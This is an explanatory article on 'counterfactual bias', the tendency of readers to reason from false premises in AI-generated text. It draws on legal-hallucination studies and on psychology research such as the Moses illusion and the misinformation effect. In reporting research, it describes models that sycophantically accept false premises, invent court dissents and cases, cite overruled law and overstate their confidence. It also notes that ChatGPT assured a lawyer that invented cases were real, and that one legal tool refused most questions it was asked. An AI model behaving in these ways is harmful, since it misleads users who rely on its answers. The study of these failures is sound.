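# Counterfactual bias: how people accept false premises in AI-generated text

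## What counterfactual bias is and where the name comes from

Counterfactual bias is the tendency to treat a false factual premise in AI-generated text as true when reasoning from that text. Such text usually comes from a large language model, such as ChatGPT, which is a program that answers a user's input (the prompt) by producing one likely word after another. People ask these systems about law, medicine or purchases and act on the replies, which often rest on factual claims the user never asked about. A user shows the bias when one of those claims is false and they reason from it as if it were true.

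"Bias" here means a leaning, not prejudice; an article on AI in legal practice in the legal journal Judicature lists both senses. The name is borrowed from "contra-factual bias", a term four researchers coined in 2024 for a fault in language models. Most people who study human readers use other terms, such as overreliance and automation bias.

### A false premise and a faulty inference

In an invented example, a customer broke a contract with a small firm in March 2024, and the firm's owner asks an AI assistant how long she has to sue. The assistant writes, "Because the limitation period is six years, a claim for the breach of March 2024 can be filed until March 2030." The limitation period, which is the time the law allows for bringing a claim, is actually three years where she lives, so her claim expires in March 2027.

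The assistant correctly adds six years to March 2024 to get March 2030. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The assistant's argument is valid but unsound. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) use a more obvious example: if all pigs are animals, and all animals are birds, then all pigs are birds. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise "all animals are birds" is false.

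In a faulty inference, the error is in the step from the premise to the conclusion. If the assistant had written "the limitation period is three years, so the claim can be filed until March 2030", the premise would be true but the date would be miscalculated, and the owner could catch the mistake from the sentence alone. Rereading the original sentence would not reveal its false premise. To catch that, she has to know the limitation period already or look it up.

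A false premise does not always produce a false answer, either. Suppose the owner asks only whether she can still file in June 2026. The answer is yes whether she has six years or three. She gets the right answer but also a false belief, and she will lose the claim if she waits past March 2027. A study that scored only her answer would record a success. The distinction matters because much of the research concerns people who accept wrong answers, which can come from a false premise or a bad inference, or be given without any reasoning.

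Premises also differ in how openly they are stated. "The limitation period is six years" asserts the period. The assistant's "because" clause presents it as a known reason, and the new information in the sentence is the deadline. In linguistics, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. For example, "Why did she dissent?" presupposes that she dissented.

### The name and the Ginsburg example

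The term started with that question about a dissent. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models misstate American case law. Most of their queries were straightforward, such as which court decided a case, but for a separate test they wrote queries with deliberately false premises. They asked about a judge's dissenting opinion in a case where that judge had not dissented, and in what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it has never overruled. A model passed if it did not supply the requested information and failed if it answered uncritically, which the models often did.

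Dahl and colleagues called this contra-factual bias, and classed it as a kind of sycophancy or a general cognitive error. They worried that someone researching an unfamiliar area of law, who is often unsure of the question as well as the answer, may not know that the question contains a mistake. People who represent themselves in court are especially at risk.

*Hallucinating Law* (2024), a Stanford HAI post by the same four researchers, gives the plainest definition. A model shows counterfactual bias when it takes a factual claim in the user's question as correct, however wrong the claim is. The post's example is the question "Why did Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" Ginsburg was in the majority in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage, so a model that tries to explain why she dissented has accepted the false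 premise.

Daniel Ho, one of the four, credited the question to SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, in a radio interview, Marketplace's *AI can’t handle the truth when it comes to the law* (2024). But SCOTUSblog had asked ChatGPT something different. In *No, Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not dissent in Obergefell* (January 2023), Romoser described asking it for three noteworthy Ginsburg opinions. The first two items in the reply were correct, but the third was a dissent in *Obergefell*, which supposedly argued that the Court should have left same-sex marriage to the states. Nobody had suggested such a dissent to ChatGPT. The incident illustrates the human fault better than the model fault, because the false premise began in the model's own text and the reader was the one at risk of accepting it.

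The Ginsburg question is now a weaker test of current models. When the Marketplace interviewer put it to the free version of ChatGPT, the model corrected the premise. In tests from the spring of 2024, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) still found a commercial legal tool, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, that did not correct the premise and added further false information about the case. A year later, SCOTUSblog's *Were not there to provide entertainment* reported that newer ChatGPT models no longer invented the dissent and pushed back when the writer tried to raise doubts. However, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that models built to reason at length before answering still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of false presuppositions.

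The spelling varies. Dahl and colleagues write "contra-factual", and the ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, adopted the term as "contrafactual". In the edited transcript of the Marketplace interview, the host says "contrafactual bias", Ho replies with "the notion of counterfactual bias", and "contrafactual" appears again a few sentences later. It is unclear whether Ho misspoke or a transcriber misheard him, but he was talking about models both times. Still, the two spellings are useful for distinguishing a model's acceptance of a false premise in a prompt (contra-factual bias) from a person's acceptance of one in generated text (counterfactual bias).

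Fairness researchers have long used "counterfactual" in an unrelated sense that doesn't involve false premises. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) defines "counterfactual sentiment bias" by how much the spread of positive and negative sentiment in a model's output shifts when one sensitive detail in the prompt, such as a country, an occupation or a name, is swapped for another. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate fairness in generative models, still uses the word this way.

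### From models to readers

In the tests by Dahl and colleagues, a person writes a prompt containing a false premise, and the model builds an answer on it. A reader makes the same mistake by building a conclusion on a false premise in the model's answer. In both cases nobody challenges the premise, though everything that follows from it may be perfectly competent.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a test that scores a model's response 1 if it corrects or challenges a false presupposition and 0 if it continues as if the presupposition were true. The parallel between models and people is close enough to score people the same way. The firm's owner would score 1 if she questioned the six years and 0 if she wrote March 2030 in her diary.

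This is only a parallel, though. Stanford HAI suggests that the model fault probably comes from training models to follow instructions, and the owner has had no such training. She can also call a lawyer, and she loses money if the date is wrong. We therefore can't infer directly from results about models how often people do the same thing.

The two faults can reinforce each other. If the owner had begun by asking how best to use her six-year limitation period, a model with contra-factual bias would have repeated her mistake, and she might well have read the answer as confirmation. Sometimes a model corrects the false premise instead. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, whether a six-year limit applied to claims of retaliatory dismissal under the False Claims Act, a US statute on fraud against the government. Congress had amended the statute, and the tool explained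 the mistaken premise and cited the updated section.

Judges have described people accepting false AI-generated text as true, without giving the behavior a name. In *Noland*, a 2025 decision quoted in the British magazine Counsel, a California appeal court described a lawyer who gets invented facts and law from an AI, "takes them as real" and passes them on to the judges.

Researchers, too, mostly study counterfactual bias under other names, and few of them isolate the premise. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) is one of the closer designs. Its participants view model responses to false statements. It uses the same five statements per language across four kinds of response, and includes only statements that at least one model had failed to challenge, so that participants could not easily guess which were true. The study comes close to counterfactual bias because it tests false statements rather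 than wrong answers to a problem. However, it puts the statement in plain view, whereas the owner comes across her six years while looking for a deadline. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI errors as misinformation, Shao (2025) separates how such errors arise from how people take them up, and concedes that their supposed persuasiveness still needs empirical testing.

### Neighbouring terms

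Hallucination is plausible generated text that does not match the facts or the source it is supposed to report. It is a property of the text, whether or not anyone reads it. The assistant's figure of six years may be a hallucination, while counterfactual bias is the owner's acceptance of that figure. A premise can also be false for other reasons, for instance because the model copied it from an outdated web page.

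Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. It overlaps with contra-factual bias, since a false premise in a question often reveals what the user believes. Counterfactual bias can occur without any prior belief, as with the owner, who had no opinion about limitation periods until she read the AI-generated text.

Automation bias, which Ho brought up separately in the same interview, is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence and to look less for errors in it. The term covers alarms and numerical scores as well as prose, and final answers as well as premises, but it applies only to machines. The owner might have believed the same sentence in a leaflet, in which case her mistake would not come from any special trust in AI. Researchers would need to compare AI-generated text with human-written text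 to tell the difference.

Overreliance is the act of following AI output when it is wrong. Counterfactual bias can lead to overreliance, but each can occur without the other. The owner might accept the six-year period but sue next week anyway, so the bias would not harm her decision. Or she might follow an assistant that got the period right but made a mistake in the addition, which is overreliance without a false premise. The related term "cognitive surrender" means adopting an AI's answer with little thought of one's own, whatever is wrong with the answer.

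A few further terms describe what readers do with a response, or what others do to help them:

- **Skepticism** is recognising that a response may be wrong or may need checking.
- **Verification** is checking the response against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Asking the same chatbot again does not count. A lawyer in a suit against the airline Avianca did that in 2023, and as Marketplace recounts, ChatGPT replied that its invented cases were real.
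- **Reliance** is letting a response affect one's decision. **Appropriate reliance** is following AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.
- A **cognitive forcing function** is a design that makes users think before they accept a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first.
- The **continued influence effect** is the persistence of false information in someone's reasoning after a correction. The owner would show it if she learned that the period was three years and went on planning around 2030.

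### Supposing a premise and believing it

Reasoning from a false premise is often harmless and sometimes useful. "If the limitation period were six years, the claim would run until March 2030" is a true sentence, and the owner could say it while knowing that she has three. Philosophers and psychologists call this counterfactual reasoning. A tutorial from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, lists everyday uses such as explaining causes, forming intentions and assigning blame. A person who reasons this way accepts the conclusion only within the supposition, so the owner would not treat March 2030 as her deadline.

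Someone with counterfactual bias reasons from a false premise without knowing it is false. This makes the name slightly misleading, because counterfactual reasoning usually means reasoning from a premise one knows to be false.

People also make nearly the opposite mistake, letting what they know interfere with a supposition and rejecting a valid argument because its conclusion is absurd. Psychologists call this belief bias, and the UMBC researchers found it in language models too. Across GPT-4o, Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek, accuracy was on average 14 percentage points lower on problems with counterfactual premises than on factually realistic ones. The counterfactual problems test inference from premises that the solver can recognise as false. Belief bias depends on that recognition, because the argument has to contradict something the solver already believes. Everyone knows that pigs are not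 birds, but the owner has no belief about limitation periods that "six years" could contradict, and six years is an ordinary length for one.

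## How false premises get into generated text

The six-year limitation period could have got into the answer the owner received in several ways. She may have typed it into her question. The model may have made it up. The assistant may have taken it from an outdated web page, or misread a page that was correct. It may also have carried over from a conversation weeks earlier. The sentence looks the same in each case, so she can't tell from the text what went wrong, and the best way to check it depends on what did. For example, opening a cited page would expose a misreading, but not an error in the page itself.

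### The user's own mistake

Suppose the owner half remembers a six-year period from a dispute in another country and asks, "How should I make the best use of my six-year limitation period?" A model with contra-factual bias might suggest that she negotiate until 2028, then send a formal demand and file before March 2030. This is a competent plan built around her figure, with steps and dates she could not have produced herself, but the figure still comes only from her memory.

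A model can repeat a false premise even when it has learned the correct fact. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, each paired with a falsehood worded in five ways. When the question presupposed the falsehood, the model answered wrongly for 18 of the 25 facts. Under another wording, which the paper labels "false premise", it answered wrongly for only 3. Across all five wordings the model made 29 errors, and in 25 of them the researchers could read the true answer in the model's internal processing while its output stated the false one. The test covered only one model and a few facts, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is, but it suggests that the wording of a question can matter as much as what the model has learned.

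### Dissents that nobody wrote

Dahl and colleagues, whose experiment gave contra-factual bias its name, measured how often models accepted the false premises in such questions. They tested 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The false-dissent questions used real cases and judges. For the false-overruling questions, the researchers chose decisions that the Supreme Court has never overruled and told the model to provide only the year of the overruling.

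The researchers used 1,000 cases for each question at each level of court. A model passed if it corrected the mistake or said it did not know, because in either case it had not supplied the dissent or the year. The results therefore measure how often models accepted the premise, but not how often they corrected it.

| Model | False dissent, Supreme Court | False dissent, courts of appeals | False overruling, Supreme Court |
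|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Dahl and colleagues concluded that models accept more false premises about lower courts than about higher ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 clearly did, but PaLM 2 accepted nearly everything at both levels. They also found the overruling question harder, possibly because it is more complex. The four models did worse on that question on average, but GPT-4 did worse on dissents. The instruction to give only a year may also have contributed, since it left a model little room to object.

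Llama 2 mostly rejected premises whether or not they were true, which made it appear to have solved the problem. Asked about a false dissent, it often replied that the case or the judge did not exist. The researchers recorded these replies as successes because the model had not accepted the dissent. They measured the underlying fault in a separate test, which asked whether real cases existed. Llama 2 denied 30% of the Supreme Court cases when given only the question, and all of them when the prompt included a few worked examples. It also did worst on direct questions about case law, getting 88% wrong, compared with 58% for GPT-4.

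A model's agreement with a premise is informative only if the model would have objected to a false one. Suppose the owner thinks six years is as likely to be right as wrong, and the model never disputes a true premise. If it accepts 69% of false ones, as GPT-4 did with the Supreme Court dissents, its agreement should raise her confidence from 50% to 59% (1 divided by 1.69). If it accepts only 8%, her confidence should rise to 93%. PaLM 2's agreement should have hardly changed her confidence. Llama 2 also objects to true premises, so its objections are weak evidence that a premise is false.

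### What newer models do

The best models have improved a great deal since then. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked legal research tools 202 questions, 22 of which had false premises. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. Accuracy was higher on these 22 than on any other type of question. When asked for a case in which negligent government action violated due process rights, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional action can do so, and cited case law. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, seldom made anything up in this category, but only because it refused to answer the great majority of the questions.

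GPT-4 also handled these questions well, which is surprising given its 69% on dissents. The version was newer, and the questions were different. Dahl and colleagues had sampled cases from two centuries of case law, most of them obscure, and a model can't reject a false dissent unless it has learned who dissented. The idea of stealing sunlight is odd enough to be suspicious even without special knowledge. The owner's six years is more like a false dissent because it is an ordinary figure that happens to be wrong.

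Lexis+ AI accepted one of these less obvious false premises when Magesh and colleagues asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real Virginia case that another judge had decided. A user who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

More recent tests show large differences between models. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 51 questions with false assumptions about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer than 8% of them (about four questions). GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted 18–25%, and GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, accepted 86%. All five models came out in 2025, and newer flagship models may well do better. The 26–42% that Sathyanathan and colleagues reported for reasoning models is between these extremes.

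*RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations. The requests in each pair differed only in whether a premise was faulty, so the sound requests served as a control that would expose a model like Llama 2. The models identified only 49% of the faulty premises, but they wrongly criticised just 0.55% of the sound requests, so they were not objecting at random.

Small models that run on a user's own device can do much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one already in public use on 110 false-premise questions, some about things that do not exist. The model made up answers to 69% of the questions. Comparable models from the Gemma and Llama families did so 43 and 56 percentage points less often. The tested model also refused only 0.7% of 150 questions that did have answers.

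Researchers wrote most of these false premises on purpose, and real ones may be harder to spot. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used CREPE, a set of questions that people had posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions contain a false presupposition, and small open models answered these as fluently as the others. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound helped little. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 to questions with sound premises and 0.84 to those with unsound ones.

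Models do resist some false suggestions. *SemVerBench* (2026) added a hint to the prompts for 61 hard questions about software versions. A tentative false hint typically changed no more than two of a model's answers, while a correct hint raised one Claude Sonnet model's score from 67% to 97%. The hints suggested answers that a model could check by working through the problem, which it can't do for a limitation period.

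### Premises the model invents

A model can also supply a false premise unprompted, as ChatGPT did when it falsely told SCOTUSblog that Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*. Language models produce likely text, which is often false when it describes a court case. When Dahl and colleagues asked models who had written the majority opinion in various Supreme Court cases, each model named certain justices far too often. For Llama 2, one of them was Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century justice. Such errors are hard to notice because a well-known judge could plausibly have written the opinion.

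Dahl and colleagues also found that all four models overestimated how often their answers were correct, so the models' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The study tested direct questions, where the user at least knows which claim she asked for. The same errors can appear as background in a longer reply, where they act as premises.

Longer replies contain more such background. In the tests of legal tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research wrote 350 words on average and Lexis+ AI wrote 219. Magesh and colleagues point out that each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. If every claim had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, a reply with ten claims would have an 18% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and a reply with twenty claims would have a 33% chance.

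### Errors from sources and summaries

Many assistants now use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for documents and give them to the model along with the question. This reduces made-up claims because the model no longer has to rely only on what it learned in training. But the model can still state something false if the search returns the wrong document or if it misreads the right one.

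Legal AI tools can present overturned law as current and cite real cases to support it. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described *Casey* as it stood before 2022. In another answer, Lexis+ AI stated that Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, citing the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. Someone who reasoned from this answer would assume the law was still in force, and the citation would appear to confirm it.

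Summaries can also change who said what. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court had only described an announcement by the game's maker. Similar changes can occur in summaries of product reviews, which Alessa and colleagues have studied with readers.

It isn't always clear whether a model has invented something or misread a source. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, and Magesh and colleagues think the idea came from a 1996 court decision that the search had returned. They also suspect that the tool hides citations to overruled cases but keeps the statements drawn from them, which would make the least reliable claims the hardest to check.

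Magesh and colleagues sorted the hallucinated responses by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated responses, and faulty reasoning to 61% of Westlaw's. Sycophancy contributed to at most 6% for any tool, but only 22 of the 202 questions contained a user's error, so the low share does not show that such errors hardly matter. The figures cover false statements of every kind, including final answers, not only false premises.

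On the open web, a user's mistaken premise might also steer the search towards bad sources. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, using 100 fact-checked claims on topics such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They asked four assistants about each claim, sometimes posing as a person who wanted to verify it and sometimes as one who believed it. The believer's prompts included a question that presupposed the claim.

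The change of role made little difference. The share of cited sources with low credibility rose from 1.8% to 2.7% for GPT-4o and from 1.9% to 2.2% for GPT-5, and it fell slightly for Perplexity. The margins of error overlap for every assistant. This part of the audit rated only the sources, so it can't show how often the assistants accepted a claim when the user believed it.

Even a small share of bad sources reaches many users, because one reply can cite a lot of pages. GPT-5 averaged 20 sources per chat, and 15% of its chats included at least one disinformation site. With its "thinking" mode on, the share of low-credibility sources dropped from 2.2% to 0.4%.

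The audit was probably an easy test in one respect, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim. About 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 chats cited at least one fact-checking site. A chatbot asked about the limitation period for a small firm's contract would have no fact-check to cite.

### Errors from earlier turns and stored memory

A chatbot normally receives the earlier part of a conversation again with each new question, so a mistake in the first message is still in its input at the tenth. Some assistants also use software that saves short notes from each chat and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. If the owner mentioned six years in May, a note of it could affect an answer in September, after she had forgotten the conversation.

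The extraction step can worsen the problem by keeping the user's claim and dropping the correction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then gave models a related multiple-choice question. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without context switched to the answer the misconception suggested. This measures wrong answers rather than acceptance of a premise, although a stored misconception is a kind of premise.

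For GPT-5.2, the effect on science and medicine questions was small. It switched its answer on 1.1% of them when it saw the full conversation, and on 2.6–3.7% when it saw notes from one of three commercial memory systems. On moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7% to 18–41%. Those results are less relevant to cases like the owner's, because the user had endorsed a bad norm rather than got a fact wrong.

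The variations on the moral test show how a correction gets lost. When the simulated assistant disagreed with the user, switching with the memory system Zep fell from 25% to 16%, so Zep's notes seem to have kept some of the objection. With Mem0, which stored little more than one short note per conversation on average, the rate barely changed, from 44% to 42%. It fell to 7% when the user also admitted the mistake. If this carries over to facts, the owner would do better to write "I was wrong, it is three years" before she closes the chat than to just read the correction and leave.

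### Fidelity to the prompt and fidelity to the facts

Developers can train models to correct false premises, but there are also good reasons for a model to stick to its prompt. Suppose the owner pastes in a former adviser's letter, which wrongly gives the limitation period as six years instead of three, and asks for a summary. An accurate summary has to report six years. If the model silently changed this to three, it would misrepresent the letter, and she would never find out that the adviser had got it wrong.

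Dahl and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of hallucination. A response can contradict the prompt or the facts, and when those two conflict, it cannot fully match both. They see the right balance as partly a value judgement. People who represent themselves in court may be better off with a model that puts the facts first, while experienced lawyers, who are less easily misled, may prefer one that follows their instructions.

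A model can often avoid the choice by reporting the letter's figure of six years and adding that the statute sets three. This works only if the model has learned what the statute sets. Otherwise, it can either accept the letter's figure or raise a doubt that it cannot support. Unsupported doubts do harm too. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) argues that weak checking of presuppositions makes a model worse at answering questions in general. Llama 2's denials of real cases were an extreme example. The results of *RPCBench* suggest that recent models err much more by accepting false premises.

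Users also state false premises on purpose. A lawyer may ask how a case would go if the court accepted the other side's version of events, and a physics teacher may ask what path Mars would take if the sun went round the Earth. A model that only corrected the astronomy would not answer the teacher's question.

Models have had trouble with this too, as the tests with pigs and birds showed. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) found the 14-point gap in accuracy even though they prompted the models to reason only from the premises. The gap exceeded 30 percentage points on some forms of argument that involve negation.

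The same researchers then had the models label each statement as believable or not before reasoning. The gap shrank from 14 points to 7, and overall accuracy rose by 4%. The models are older ones, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, but the result suggests that a model can identify a premise as false and still reason from it, and that identifying it first may help.

It is still hard to tell which of the two the user wants. Words like "if" and "suppose" make this clear, but a phrase like "my six-year limitation period" does not. The model would have to ask the owner, because she may be mistaken or may have a signed agreement with the customer that extends the usual three years to six. If she has one, correcting her would itself introduce a false premise.

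## Why readers accept a premise without noticing it

Suppose the assistant writes to the firm's owner, "Send the customer a formal demand well before your six-year limitation period ends." She can weigh, follow or ignore this advice about a letter without considering whether the period is six years. Philosophers and psychologists have described several ways this happens, mostly in work older than chatbots. Some of that work explains why a reader lets a claim pass, and some explains why she comes to believe it.

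### Adding what a sentence takes for granted

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treated presuppositions as attitudes of people rather than properties of sentences. On his account, the people in a conversation share a common ground, the set of things they all accept, and a speaker presupposes whatever she treats as already part of it.

Speakers often presuppose things their listeners have never heard. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained why this rarely causes trouble. Under what he called the rule of accommodation, when someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence". A listener who hears "All Fred's children are asleep" takes it for granted that Fred has children, and it would be odd for the speaker to then add "and Fred has children".

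David Lewis's "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979) contrasts conversation with baseball. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking there does not create the fourth ball he needed. In a conversation, the score includes what the participants take for granted, and it tends to change so that what someone says becomes correct.

The rule applies only if nobody objects. "Your six-year limitation period" presupposes that such a period exists, and if the owner doesn't object, the conversation continues as if it does. If she then types, "So when should I send the demand?", her own question depends on the six-year period too.

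People can accommodate a premise without believing it. Lewis allowed that they may take something for granted sincerely or only for the sake of argument, so the owner could follow the advice to the end and still wonder about the six years. The rule may also have a limit. A listener might fill a gap with whatever the sentence requires, but the MIT lecture notes *Philosophy of Language* raise the question of whether she would give up something she already believed. An owner who knew the period was three years would probably object, but this owner had no prior belief about it. Lewis's paper is an analysis of language without an experiment, and it offers no estimate of how often people object.

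### The Moses illusion

Even people who know the truth can miss a false premise. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments on this in 1981, and *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates these and two decades of later ones.

In the first experiment, participants saw four such questions on a screen for five seconds each and missed the wrong term 52.3% of the time. Erickson and Mattson ruled out ignorance as the explanation by testing whether participants knew the right answers. When they turned the questions into true-or-false statements, the rate fell to 26.5%. The drop suggests that people miss more wrong terms when they are busy answering, although the researchers had also switched from a screen to a printed booklet.

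The usual explanation is that readers compare a sentence with memory only roughly, and look closely when the mismatch is large. People often miss the error in the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice the error. In 1990, Van Oostendorp and de Mul varied how closely the substitute was related to the correct name, and found that people missed 29% of closely related substitutes but only 16% of loosely related ones.

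Studying the relevant facts just before a test does little to help people notice substitutions. In Reder and Kusbit (1991), participants who had done so answered faster but still missed 31% of the substitutions, compared with 35% for those who had not studied.

The position of the false detail matters more. Brédart and Modolo (1988) used sentences that begin with "It was", which draw attention to the next phrase. People missed 9.2% of the errors when the wrong word was in that phrase, and 34.1% when it was elsewhere in the sentence. Baker and Wagner (1987) put false information into the main clause or a subordinate clause of written sentences. Readers caught 80% of the errors in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. In its original answer, the assistant put the six years in a subordinate clause beginning with "because".

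Barton and Sanford (1993) came closest to testing presupposition itself. They asked where the authorities should bury the survivors of an air crash, and 60% of participants noticed that survivors are alive. When the question instead used "the injured" or a similar term, which only presupposes that the people are alive, 17.5% noticed.

A reader's task also affects detection. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) found that people caught 62% of the distorted questions when they only had to look for errors, and 40% when they also had to answer. According to Büttner's notes, the difference may be in how ready people are to call a question wrong, rather than how well they can see that it is. Either way, the owner is like the people who also had to answer, because she is trying to get a date for her diary.

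All these experiments concern false premises or false details, not wrong answers. "Two" is the right answer to the ark question even though the question names the wrong person. But in the Moses illusion people fail to use knowledge they have, and the owner knows nothing about limitation periods. The illusion applies better to a friend of hers who is a lawyer, knows that the period is three years, and glances over the assistant's advice as a favour. The friend could miss the error because "six years" is similar enough to the correct period to pass a rough comparison.

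### Leading questions and planted details

In 1975, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed students a short film of a car accident. She asked some of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of this group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of students whose question had not mentioned it.

In another experiment in the same paper, participants were roughly twice as likely to claim they had seen a nonexistent object when an earlier question had presupposed it as when the question had asked about it directly. A week after the questions, they claimed to have seen 29.2% of the presupposed objects, 15.6% of those they had been asked about directly (as in "Did you see a barn?"), and 8.4% of those that had not been mentioned.

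Hundreds of studies have followed, and psychologists now call the result the misinformation effect. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the factors that strengthen it, including time and repetition. As people's memory of an event fades, they are less able to detect discrepancies and accept more false details. Mitchell and Zaragoza (1996) tested repetition by showing people a film of a burglary and giving them misinformation either once or three times. The effect was stronger when the misinformation was repeated, especially through different channels.

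McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in 1985 that such experiments do not necessarily show that memory changed. Some participants may never have noticed the original detail, and may report the false one because they trust the experimenter. The distinction matters a great deal in court, where the question is whether the witness's original memory still exists, but it matters less for counterfactual bias, because the person accepts the false detail either way. The owner is like the participants who never noticed the original detail, since she never knew the true figure.

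### The presumption of truth

According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are being honest and do not consider the alternative unless something triggers suspicion. Triggers include an apparent motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this presumption reasonable because most of what people tell each other is honest and checking everything would take too long.

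Clare and Levine (2019) found that people rarely think about whether a message is honest unless prompted. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, apply this to people who use an organisation's chatbot to get something done and so are not trying to judge whether its claims are true. They also mention Shaw and Nave's suggestion that regular use may lead to cognitive surrender.

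The six-year claim would set off none of these triggers. The assistant has no obvious reason to deceive the owner, its answer is consistent, and she knows nothing that contradicts it.

It is less clear that Levine's theory applies to machines, because it is about deception, and a model can give a false figure without anyone having lied. A person could be sure that a chatbot has no motive to lie and still doubt its accuracy, as she might doubt an honest friend with a bad memory. Blanchard and colleagues treat it as an open question how readily people accept unverified output from AI advisers, and why. They want comparisons with ordinary search and with non-AI sources.

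### Fluency and repetition

People also judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it is to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones.

Repetition has a similar effect, probably because a familiar statement is easier to process. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that it works even on people who know the answer. Having already seen a claim such as "a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" made participants rate it as more true, even when a separate test showed that they knew the skirt was a kilt.

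Participants in both experiments rated isolated statements and did not have to draw conclusions from them. The experiments therefore show how a premise gains credibility, but not how people then use it. The effects are also modest. Repetition shifts ratings along a scale, but people who know what a kilt is do not generally become convinced that it is a sari.

### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

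Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves believing it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. Descartes held the more intuitive view that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert sided with Spinoza and tested his view.

In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert, Krull and Malone taught people the supposed meanings of foreign words, with statements such as "A monishna is a star". After each statement, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials, a tone interrupted participants just afterwards, and they had to press a button. If people believe a statement first and reject it later, an interruption should make them more likely to keep believing false statements. Participants did later remember 33% of the false statements as true after an interruption, compared with 21% without one. Interruptions did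 not make them remember more true statements as false.

A second study, by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), is closer to counterfactual bias because participants used the false statements in a decision. They read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red, then recommended a prison sentence. Some also had to watch for a certain digit while reading. These distracted readers recommended about 11 years when the false details made the crime worse and about 6 when they made it milder. Undistracted readers recommended about 7 and 6 years. So false premises influenced people even though the experimenters had openly marked them as false.

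Later researchers questioned how far this generalises. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out that being told a monishna is not a star gives a person almost no information, so there is little to remember. When they used statements whose denial was informative, interruptions no longer led people to remember false statements as true. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) used claims that people could judge from what they already knew, such as "soft soap is edible". Participants rejected these even when interrupted.

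Isberner and Richter (2013) found signs that readers check whether a text is plausible even when they don't intend to. Participants read short stories and only had to judge whether a word was spelled correctly, yet they were slower to answer "yes" when the word made the story implausible.

The critics' results suggest that Gilbert's claim is too strong as a rule for all statements, because readers routinely reject what clashes with their knowledge. But both accounts predict that the owner will accept the six years. If Gilbert is right, she believes them when she reads them and has no reason to take the second step. If his critics are right, she quickly checks them against what she knows and finds nothing to contradict them.

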